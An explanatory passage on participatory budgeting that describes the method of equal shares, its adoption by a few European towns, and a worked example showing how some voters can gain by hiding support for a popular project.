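The computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced a fairer rule, the *method of equal shares*, in 2020, and extended it with Grzegorz Pierczyński to projects with different costs. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here $100, to spend only on projects they support. A project's supporters split its cost as equally as their remaining money allows. The rule repeatedly selects the project that gives its supporters the most value for what they pay.

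In the example, each northern voter pays $50 for the first northern project and $50 for the second, leaving nothing for the third. Each southern voter pays $75 for the southern project. The city funds two northern projects and one southern one. The remaining $10,000 is too little for another project. When more is left over, a city needs another rule for spending it.

Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used the method of equal shares in 2023. In an experiment with a fictional city budget, Joshua Yang, Carina Hausladen and colleagues (2024) found that participants thought this method fairer than the older rule of funding the projects with the most votes. The participants also wanted the money to be spread fairly across districts, which helps explain their preference. But a city that wants its funded projects to have the highest total number of votes may reasonably prefer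 the older rule.

Neither rule prevents strategic voting. When people can vote for only a few projects, they have a reason to abandon a favorite that is unlikely to win. Under equal shares, they may instead leave a popular project off their ballots and let others pay for it.

Suppose all 1,000 voters want a park that costs $40,000. Half also want a library for $32,000, and the other half also want a sports field for $30,000. If everyone votes honestly, the park costs each voter $40 and leaves each with $60 of their $100. Each group of 500 then has $30,000 left, which is exactly enough for the sports field but $2,000 too little for the library, so the city builds the park and the sports field.

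Now suppose 100 library supporters pretend not to want the park. The other 900 voters pay about $44.44 each for it, so the sports field's supporters have only about $27,800 left and can't afford their project. The library's supporters have about $32,200, because the 100 who didn't pay for the park still have their full $100 each. The city builds the park and the library, so those 100 voters get both projects they wanted by hiding their support for one.

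A strategy-proof rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate. When a city sets the budget of a single program, it can use the median of everyone's preferred amount, but this does not work for a park or a library, which is built whole or not at all. Peters proved in 2018 that when voters can approve as many options as they like, no rule for choosing a fixed number of winners can be both strategy-proof and even weakly proportional. A city that wants to protect minorities therefore has to accept some opportunity for strategic voting.

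Researchers can't tell from the ballots alone how often people vote strategically, because someone who leaves the park off a ballot to save money for the library casts the same vote as someone who dislikes parks. For the strategy to work, voters also need a good idea of how others will vote. If too many library supporters assume that the park is safe, it may lose the votes it needs. Cities can make other people's votes harder to predict by keeping the running totals secret until voting closes, though residents may still guess which project is the most popular.
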